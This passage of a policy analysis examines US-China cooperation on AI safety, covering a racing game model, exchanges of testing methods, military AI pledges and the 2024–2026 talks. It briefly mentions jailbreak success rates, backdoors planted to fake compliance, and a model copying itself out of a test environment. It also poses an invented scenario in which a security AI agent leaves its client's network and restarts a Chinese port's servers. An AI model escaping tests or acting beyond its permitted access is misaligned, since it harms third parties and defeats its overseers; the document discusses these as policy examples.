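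Such an official might prefer the partnership described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which the United States would lead with its allies and without China. The United States and its allies make most or all of the world's most advanced chips and have a clear lead in talent. Goldstein and Salib's warning about preventive attack is an obvious objection, because the prospect of a larger allied lead would give China more reason to act before the lead grew.

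### The race in numbers

Goldstein and Salib argue without a formal model, but a simple one shows how shared ownership could change a government's choice. In this model, each country either cooperates or races, and each outcome has a pair of scores in arbitrary units of economic gain, with the American score first.

| | China cooperates | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
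| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without shared ownership, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by cooperating. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

If each country owns a share *s* of the other's gains, it keeps 1 − *s* of its own and collects *s* of its rival's.

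- If China cooperates, the United States gets 3 by cooperating, because 3(1 − *s*) + 3*s* = 3, and 4(1 − *s*) by racing. Cooperating is better when 3 > 4 − 4*s*, which means *s* > 1/4.
- If China races, the United States gets 4*s* by cooperating, all of it from its share of China's winnings, and 1 by racing. Cooperating is better when 4*s* > 1, which again means *s* > 1/4.

Once the share exceeds one quarter, each country does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Goldstein and Salib propose an equal split, so *s* is one half. By cooperating, the United States then gets 3 instead of 2 if China cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. Each government has to trust the other to pay the agreed share, but not to hold back.

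The model counts only gains that two owners can divide, and military advantage can't be divided. No dividend makes up for the other navy being able to find your submarines. Suppose that a country that races alone also gains a military advantage worth *m*, and that its rival loses the same amount. Cooperating is then better only when *s* exceeds (1 + *m*)/4. With *m* at 1, a quarter of the economic prize, the threshold rises to one half, and an equal split no longer gives either side a reason to cooperate. With *m* at 3, each country would need to own more than all of the other's gains. Goldstein and Salib would say that their laboratory keeps *m* at zero because both armies get the same model. That is true only while nobody has a better model, and even then the two armies would connect the shared one to different weapons and data.

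Ownership also has value only if the other government honours it, and the country hosting the laboratory could seize its chips, buildings and staff. If each side thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will pay, the expected share falls to *q* times *s*, so an equal split works only if *q* is above one half. A government that has just broken the agreement by racing is unlikely to keep paying dividends.

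A government can quickly cut off access to AI models. The United States restricted exports of Anthropic's models three days after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and in July it still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users.

The numbers also depend on both countries preferring to win alone rather than cooperate, which may not be true of China. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University treats China's emphasis on wide adoption as a rational strategy in its own right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race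 takes hold.

Suppose that winning alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Each country now prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to race only if the other races. To choose cooperation, a country needs to think the chance *p* that the other will cooperate is better than even, because 3*p* exceeds 2*p* + (1 − *p*) once *p* is above one half. It doesn't need to own any of the other's gains. Information about the other side would matter a great deal here, but almost not at all under the original payoffs, where racing is the better choice whatever the other does. Sheehan assumes something close to the revised payoffs in arguing that leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety work will assume the worst.

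### Safety tests and incident reports

Most of the smaller proposals try to supply that information. Castro would limit cooperation to dangers that cross borders, such as a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon, and exclude local ones, such as a self-driving car that fails in Shenzhen. Researchers would record failures, such as a model writing malicious code, and share them through technical channels. They would also hold joint red-team exercises, with strict protection for intellectual property, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Castro says none of this requires trust.

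That is more convincing for the reports than for the exercises. Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers in safety research with a rival:

- the work may make AI more capable in general;
- it may help the rival more;
- it may expose secrets, since nobody can model an AI attack on a power grid without describing the grid;
- it may let one side plant a hidden flaw in shared tools.

Bucknall and colleagues judge four kinds of joint work against these dangers, and find shared protocols and research on verification less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. That makes a common definition of an AI incident less risky than Castro's red-team exercises. Even verification research could go wrong if one country hid a backdoor that let it fake compliance, so they suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

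Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, propose reducing the leakage by sharing test methods but not results. The two countries could discuss how to organise a red team, or how to use one model to attack another. They could also compare laboratory studies that measure whether AI helps people of varying skill make a dangerous compound, with a harmless substance standing in for the compound. Neither country would reveal the tricks that made its own models misbehave. Knight and Singer would also have the countries discuss safeguards that work outside the model, namely filters and usage limits, but would rule out anything that needs access to its inner workings.

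The United States would gain from better Chinese safeguards. Knight and Singer cite American government tests in which standard tricks for evading safety controls drew harmful answers from a 2025 DeepSeek model 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. Anyone can download that model, including people who want to attack Americans. But China has some catching up to do before an exchange is worth much. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year.

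Sheehan would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability, even with an adversary, and gives the example of one that makes models 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Nobody will have such precise figures for real techniques, and Sheehan concedes that testing for a new capability can be close to building it. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's system of registering models, testing them and labelling their output, without copying its censorship. Trading American safety research for Chinese regulatory experience would come closer to combining the two countries' strengths than the joint laboratory would, and neither side would have to give up chips or markets.

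Knight and Singer use gene editing to show that countries' practices can converge without a treaty. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, the government punished He, outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes and set up a national ethics committee. China's rules now broadly match those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. AI is a much harder test because countries hope it will help them win wars and dominate industries, which none expected of edited babies.

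Open-weight models are a more sensitive subject. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues for shared norms before each country's own rules become too hard to align. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint work on securing open-weight models, but warn that Beijing would treat pressure to restrict them as an attack on its industry.

### Measures on military AI

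Experts disagree about whether military AI is the easiest or the hardest place to start. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls it the most tractable issue, because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. CNAS wants officials to work out what human control means in nuclear operations, and then to discuss conventional weapons, including what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. Sun Chenghao, writing in the Tsinghua collection, advises against rushing into substantive military talks and wants other nuclear powers to adopt the 2024 pledge on human control. Beijing sees civilian risks as easier to address, perhaps because China has the weaker nuclear force and more reason to keep its details secret.

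Participants in the dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have also debated which dangers to tackle first. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of an AI-triggered crisis. She suggests counting the foreseeable scenarios instead, or starting with the systems closest to deployment.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, responds that the difficulty goes beyond priorities. Outsiders struggle to tell military AI software from civilian software, and they also struggle to tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Kahl calls this the "double-distinguishability problem", and it makes a ban on AI in particular weapons very hard to check. He proposes eight measures that avoid such a ban. The most useful are probably these:

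- Each military would notify the other before exercises with drone swarms or other AI systems.
- A human would have to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when one country's fighters intercept the other's aircraft.
- Neither government would use AI to fake or alter official messages between them.
- Neither would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications.

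Notice of exercises is the easiest of these to check, because satellites and radar can detect a drone swarm but outside observers cannot tell who authorised a missile. In the Brookings exchange, Sun makes the related point that the human in many supposedly supervised systems only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

The most practical proposal, from Qi Haotian of Peking University in the Tsinghua collection, is a communication channel used only to establish whether an AI anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. Each side would fill in a short template covering the time, the sector affected, any signs of faking, its confidence about who was responsible and the steps it had taken to contain the problem, and assigning blame would come later. In the same volume, Dong Ting of Tsinghua recalls that one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis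 took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. On several occasions, the hotline that followed gave leaders time to check before they acted, though it settled no Cold War dispute. An AI incident channel could work in the same way if officials keep its purpose as narrow as Qi suggests.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects on which talks might make progress. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, draft laws, company white papers and papers that companies published with new models. They left out international declarations to capture what each country tells its own people. Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance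 method each discussed. Two authors then rated how much the Chinese and American documents overlapped on each topic.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
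| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data and compute; liability; trial projects |

The two countries agree most on the least dangerous subjects, such as making products reliable and keeping users well informed. This would help companies that sell abroad but would do little to prevent a catastrophe. On dangerous capabilities, they sometimes use the same words for different concerns. One Chinese think tank tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classified it as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. The test in American documents was whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than the internet already does. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference.

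Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products. An industry group that labels AI-generated content would admit Chinese companies, and unofficial dialogues would compare rules on registration and compute thresholds.

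The sample limits how far these results apply. The American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has since rescinded. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. To a large extent, the study compares the Biden White House with Chinese firms. The ratings also rest on the researchers' judgement, with no statistical check on whether independent readers would have agreed. Chinese policy has also changed since the study. Knight and Singer report that a September 2025 government framework warns of AI that helps people make weapons or replicates itself beyond human control. A new count would probably find more agreement on dangerous capabilities and less on anything that depended on Biden's order.

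### The case for and against talks

Supporters of official talks don't expect a treaty. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials say talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. CNAS adds that diplomacy lets Washington deliver firm warnings, and that China will look unreasonable if it grandstands. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants talks to gain time for keeping AI under control, because it considers time scarcer than chips, energy or money. An expert in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) suggests starting with synthetic DNA. The two governments might agree to screen orders for it, since neither wants a private group to make a biological weapon.

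Opponents see talks as cover for delay. In WVIA's radio interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the first official AI talks in 2024, says the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage then. He says it may now see an opportunity to sell its models around the world while Americans argue about slowing down. This objection is serious for any agreement that asks American companies to pause, but much weaker for an exchange of testing methods, which delays nobody. Center also says that more Chinese researchers now take AI's risks seriously and that China's leaders discuss them more openly.

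The Los Angeles Times reported before the September summit that senior American officials doubted whether any agreement could be enforced or verified. The modest exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would need no enforcement, but both governments could ignore what they hear.

Leakage of know-how is a real risk, because officials who know how a rival tests its models also learn something about what those models can do. The risk grows as cooperation deepens, from small for a glossary or an incident report to considerable for joint evaluations. A joint laboratory would transfer know-how by design.

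Bargaining over chips worries both sides. Americans fear that China will offer safety promises in return for advanced chips. According to The Korea Times, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Some American proposals would confirm that suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities, though he too would keep export controls off the agenda. Sheehan, The Korea Times, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to separate safety from trade. That separation rules out the joint laboratory, because an equal split of inference compute would require Washington to let China have as much as the United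 States.

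## Official talks and pledges, 2024 to 2026

So far the two governments have tried only modest cooperation on AI. Between May 2024 and November 2026, their officials held one round of specialist talks, their presidents made one matching pledge about nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue and set up the incident channel. These are political commitments at most, and some appear in only one government's account.

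### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator.

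The Americans were technology specialists, while a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led the Chinese side. The Geopolitechs newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing valued the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. Washington wanted a specialist channel for managing risk.

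The two governments' accounts of the talks barely overlapped. The White House reported that the two sides had discussed their approaches to AI safety and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". China's foreign ministry called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The objection was unlikely to succeed. American officials had said beforehand that their technology controls weren't up for negotiation, and on the day of the talks Biden announced that tariffs on Chinese semiconductors would rise from 25 to 50 per cent.

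No second round followed. As late as August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry still said one would take place at an appropriate time. Neither government publicly explained why it was dropped. The American election explains the lack of talks after November, but not over the summer. Probably neither side had much reason to want another round. Americans who wanted a technical exchange had little to gain from another day with diplomats, and China could hardly use the talks to improve the relationship if Washington would not discuss chips. Neither side had promised anything in Geneva, so letting the talks lapse broke no commitment.

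### The nuclear statement of November 2024

President Biden held his last meeting with Xi on 16 November 2024 in Lima, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to both governments, the two leaders agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They signed no document, but outsiders could confirm the commitment by comparing the two governments' accounts.

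The United States gained a promise from China to keep nuclear launches under human control. Washington had made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do so too. China gave up very little, because Xi has spent more than a decade bringing the armed forces under his personal control and is unlikely to hand the launch decision to a machine.

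The pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information a leader would rely on to make it. In a nuclear alert, satellites detect the heat of a possible launch, software classifies whether it is a missile, officers brief the leader, and the leader decides. If an AI system mistook a rocket test for an attack, a human would still decide, but on false information. This gap is more dangerous when leaders have less time to decide. The Pentagon reports that China is building the ability to fire its missiles on warning, before an incoming strike lands, which would leave its leaders minutes to check the software's assessment.

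Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the pledge to leave nuclear decisions under human control. In the United States, the pledge has some support from Congress, which used the annual defence act in December 2024 to make it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. That gives the pledge a better chance of outlasting Biden's presidency than the Geneva talks had, though the act applies only to the United States.

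### Beijing, May 2026

Official talks on AI then stopped for about a year and a half, resuming after Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13 to 15 May 2026. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the visit and concluded that Washington "came away advertising deals" and Beijing "came away advertising a doctrine". The doctrine was "constructive strategic stability", China's new name for the relationship, and was not specific to AI.

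The White House fact sheet dealt with two new boards for trade and investment and with Iran, according to The Federal, an Indian news site. Only Beijing made a formal announcement about AI. On 19 May, four days after Trump left, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that Guo was confirming earlier remarks by Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury secretary.

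Guo gave no date, agenda or lead agency. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. That was generous, since the dialogue had not yet had its first meeting. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious and treated the new channels as an uncertain promise.

### Washington, September 2026

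In July the two governments were planning to hold their first AI talks under Trump in September, before Xi's return visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a trade negotiation between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The official report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covered AI in one sentence at the end. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent concentrated that weekend on creating the incident channel.

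The officials who negotiate tariffs also negotiated the AI agreement, whereas the White House's security staff and the State Department had led in 2024. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva delegations never really had. But it also means the same officials handle AI, tariffs and minerals, even though Sheehan and other supporters of talks want to keep safety separate from trade. If the trade truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too.

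Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that super intelligence (SI), the administration's new term for AI, would be a big topic, but that it should stay "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi was less relaxed and said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

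The two governments then published separate lists of results, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their text on AI is nearly the same, so officials had probably agreed on the wording together. Both lists provide for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

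The two governments' accounts differ slightly, mostly on how far the work had progressed. The White House wrote that the two countries had established a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would next meet "by November 2026". In the Chinese list, the two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". Both accounts record an agreement to set up the incident channel, and neither gives a date for it.

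Trump also claimed that Xi liked the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could go on discussing the matter, which was a polite way of declining to use the name. The two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Each president gained something and gave up little. Trump had a result to announce without restraining any American company, and Xi had a standing dialogue in which the United States treats China as its equal. American and Chinese officials would also have a channel for warning each other if they finished setting it up. But neither list includes anything like the exchange at the centre of a joint doctrine. The United States offered no commercial incentives, and no third country is involved.

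### New York and Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He warned the audience not to have illusions about the two countries' differences.

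Comparing pre-release testing methods is the most useful step either government has proposed. It is close to Knight and Singer's idea of sharing test methods while keeping the results secret, and it could start with work both countries already do. CAISI tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and Chinese regulators assess chatbots before public release, though largely for forbidden content. The testers would probably need several meetings to work out which of their tests measure the same thing. However, Bessent said "expect", which is not a commitment. Xinhua's report of the same evening, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned a dialogue on artificial intelligence to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but no exchange of testing methods.

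Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit and three days after the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xi also said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as something the two presidents agreed, and does not mention weapons or military decisions.

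The next day Bessent told CNBC, an American business channel, that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes three versions of it from one interview:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
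- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version covers everything from a nuclear launch to a patrol drone's choice of target. The other two cover only major actions, and the third applies only to launching an operation, not to the weeks that follow. A general trying to comply would need to know which version Xi had accepted.

VOA, the American government's broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding. The White House had published no account of the meeting by 20 November, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analysis by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Bessent was sitting beside Trump at the start of the meeting and would have known what the two presidents discussed, so his claim deserves some weight. Xi's general remark about human control is also consistent with it. But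 a Treasury secretary has no say over how either army fights, and nobody can hold China to the understanding until Beijing publishes its own statement of it.

Trump added to the uncertainty at a press conference on 20 November, when he said the two presidents would "do some joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". This was quite a change from September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same event Trump said "whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead. That seems right, and the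 two aims conflict less than they seem to, since rivals can share a warning system without sharing anything else.

Trump and Xi also passed up an easy chance to renew the Lima pledge when they met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen the same day. The three issued a declaration of four short points, which appears in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not mention AI or human control over launches. One more sentence could have extended the pledge to Russia, which was not a party to the Lima statement. The omission may have been an oversight, since the declaration also covered UN reform, petroleum and the International Criminal Court, or somebody may have objected.

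### How far the two records match

The table sets out what each government has put on record, in writing unless it indicates otherwise.

| Meeting | American record | Chinese record | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Approaches to AI safety, and concern about Chinese misuse | The UN as main channel, and objection to American restrictions | Poor |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Full |
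| Beijing, May 2026 | Remarks by Bessent on a dialogue | Agreement to hold a government dialogue | Partial |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI Dialogue, and a channel for SI incidents | AI Dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Nearly full |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions and "joint guardrails", both announced orally | Xi's call for human control of AI in general | Poor |

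The two governments' records agree most when the subject is narrow and the promise requires little. They differ most on the two occasions when one government wanted to discuss a subject the other preferred to avoid, which was chips in Geneva and apparently the armed forces in Shenzhen.

The difference in names has received more attention than it deserves, since Xinhua's "AI" and the White House's "SI" evidently mean the same thing. There is a small risk of confusion because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly everything. An official with that meaning in mind might not count an accident with an ordinary model as an "SI incident", a reading the Chinese wording doesn't allow. A single line in an annex could settle the question.

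The two governments differ more over the word "control." In Lima the two presidents spoke of human control, and Xi still does. Bessent spoke of human judgment being "in command" on 10 November and of a human being "involved" on 20 November. The second wording is weaker, perhaps only because Bessent was speaking off the cuff. Someone in control can refuse and has enough information to know when to, while someone who is involved may give only the formal approval that Sun Chenghao described. Officials drafting a written version would have to choose one of these terms.

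### What the two governments have not defined

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would then tell the other. A definition could depend on the harm done, as in the European Union's AI Act, which counts deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. That would be easy to apply but would leave out near misses, such as a model that copied itself out of a test environment before engineers shut it down. The company and its government would rather not report such a case because the other government would learn a great deal from it. A definition could instead depend on the cause and count any unexpected behaviour by an AI system, but the channel would then be in constant use. Cases in which criminals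 use a working model to break into a bank would also be hard to classify, since the model has done what its user wanted.

It is also unclear who would answer. On the American side, the Treasury negotiated the channel, the State Department and the National Security Council ran the earlier talks, and the Pentagon will have its own memorandum with the Chinese military. On the Chinese side, the candidates include the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the ministries that came to Geneva. Which office answers matters less than how much authority it has. The two countries have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence link since 2008, and neither has worked well in a crisis. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused to take the American defence secretary's call. Chinese officials often refuse to talk when they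 are angry, which makes an emergency line less reliable.

Bessent's "major military operation" has no agreed meaning either. American joint doctrine defines a major operation as a series of battles, engagements and strikes that commanders coordinate to reach a larger objective. Under that definition the pledge rules out almost nothing, because no country starts a campaign without someone ordering it. The risky decisions are smaller and faster. A drone ship could start a war by firing when another vessel comes too close, as could software that answers a cyberattack by disabling the computers it came from.

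No one has said how much human involvement is enough. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 targets and an officer has 20 minutes to approve them. The officer would have 12 seconds for each, enough to read a name and a grid reference but not to question them. Bessent's wording would allow this. It would also allow a commander to write the rules in the morning and let machines apply them all day. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. According to Liao, the Chinese military wants AI because it would speed up decisions, and other militaries almost certainly want it for the same reason. Whether either country could check the other's compliance with even a precise rule is a harder question, and depends on the available verification methods.

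### An incident, hour by hour

Liao also complains that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a conflict. The following scenario is invented and deliberately undramatic.

An American security company runs an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in the computers of a client, a shipping line. The agent finds a valid password for a business partner's system and follows the connection into the network of a port in eastern China. At two in the morning, it detects what looks like a fault there and restarts the servers that schedule the cranes. The cranes stop, including some that were loading supplies for the Chinese navy.

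The port reports the failure quickly, because Chinese rules in effect since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. By four o'clock investigators have traced the commands to rented servers in Virginia. They see a machine-speed intrusion from the United States into a port that the navy uses. They can't tell that an AI agent sent the commands, since a human attacker with a prepared script would leave much the same traces. So the first gap is that nobody in Beijing has any reason to treat this as an AI incident. Officials there would treat it as a cyberattack and might not think to use the new channel.

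Meanwhile the company has noticed that its agent left the client's network, stopped it, and called its lawyers. California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But this company only uses another developer's model, so the law may not apply to it. The U.S. government doesn't know about the incident, so it can't warn Beijing. If Beijing uses the channel at five o'clock, the American official who answers will truthfully say that Washington has no information, but a guilty government would give the same answer.

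At eight o'clock the company tells the FBI, and the news reaches the American official who runs the hotline, who calls Beijing and explains that it was an accident. Suppose the Chinese think an accident and an attack are equally likely before the call. An innocent government that knew the facts would probably call, say nine times out of ten. A guilty one might well make the same call, say six times out of ten, because it loses nothing by lying. The chance that it was an accident is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, up from 50, so the call does little to reassure the Chinese.

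Now suppose the company reported the problem at once, and the American call reached Beijing before investigators had traced the commands. A guilty government would volunteer that its own country's servers were responsible perhaps one time in ten. The same calculation then gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent. The figures are made up, but the conclusion that an early warning is far more convincing than a late explanation doesn't depend much on them. The most useful reform would therefore be a domestic rule in each country requiring companies to tell their own government within an hour or two when one of their AI systems causes trouble abroad. The American rule would conflict with the light regulation that the administration prefers.

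Beijing would next want proof, starting with the agent's logs. Neither government has promised to provide any proof, and the logs would contain the client's secrets and possibly the security company's methods. Qi Haotian's short template would help because an official could fill it in without handing over the logs. Beijing could at least check the reported time against its own records.

Meanwhile, the Chinese military may be preparing a response in case the port was only the start. If its software automatically disabled the servers in Virginia, that would break the first of Bessent's three versions, because a machine would have made a military decision. It would probably not break the other two, since disabling a few servers is hardly a major operation. An American company whose servers were disabled might then report an attack from China, and the two governments would have to explain both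 incidents over a single line.

Even a badly designed channel would be better than none. In the hypothetical case, an official with a duty to call gives Beijing the facts after six hours. Without a channel, Beijing would learn them from a newspaper leak after a day or two. China might still hold back its response for those six hours because it knew a call could come.

### What the Miami summit could settle

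Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's Doral resort in Miami. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, both leaders confirmed the meeting in September. It is unclear what the Dialogue's promised November exchange referred to. The Korea Times suggested in September that it meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and if so, the two governments may treat Xi's few sentences there as fulfilling the promise. A date for a meeting of specialists, including the testing bodies of both countries, would be a better sign of progress than another conversation between the presidents.

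The incident channel would be the easiest to finish in Miami. The two governments need only name an office on each side, guarantee that someone with authority will answer at any hour, and adopt a provisional definition of an incident that they can correct after a year. None of this needs money or legislation. That matters because the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and one analyst told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver on promises to China.

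A written version of the military understanding would be harder but more valuable. The simplest way would be to repeat the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons under Trump's name and add one on other forces, using whichever of Bessent's wordings both militaries can accept. The Lima sentence should be easy to agree on, unless Trump minds repeating something Biden agreed to. The second sentence would need the Pentagon and the Chinese military to take part, and neither has had a visible role in the AI talks so far. "Joint guardrails" could turn out to mean any of these things or none of them.

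Trade may well crowd AI off the agenda. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China wants to stop further American chip restrictions before then. Alicia García Herrero, the Natixis economist, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Xi's officials need to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the summit. The same officials handle AI, so they will be tempted to offer progress on one subject in return for concessions on the other. Chips would probably take priority, because both sides can judge what a concession on them is worth.

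## Chip export controls and military competition

The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips on 7 October 2022. Since then it has tightened the limits, blocked a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them, allowed that chip again in exchange for a share of the revenue, licensed a much more powerful one, and restricted the renting of chips abroad. Most of these changes come from a disagreement among U.S. officials over whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. The disagreement matters for a joint doctrine because, of the incentives the United States could offer, advanced chips are probably what China most lacks.

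### From a ban to a share of the revenue

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, wrote the 2022 rule, which covered advanced chips, the machines that make them, and supercomputers. Shortly before, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained that Washington could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*.

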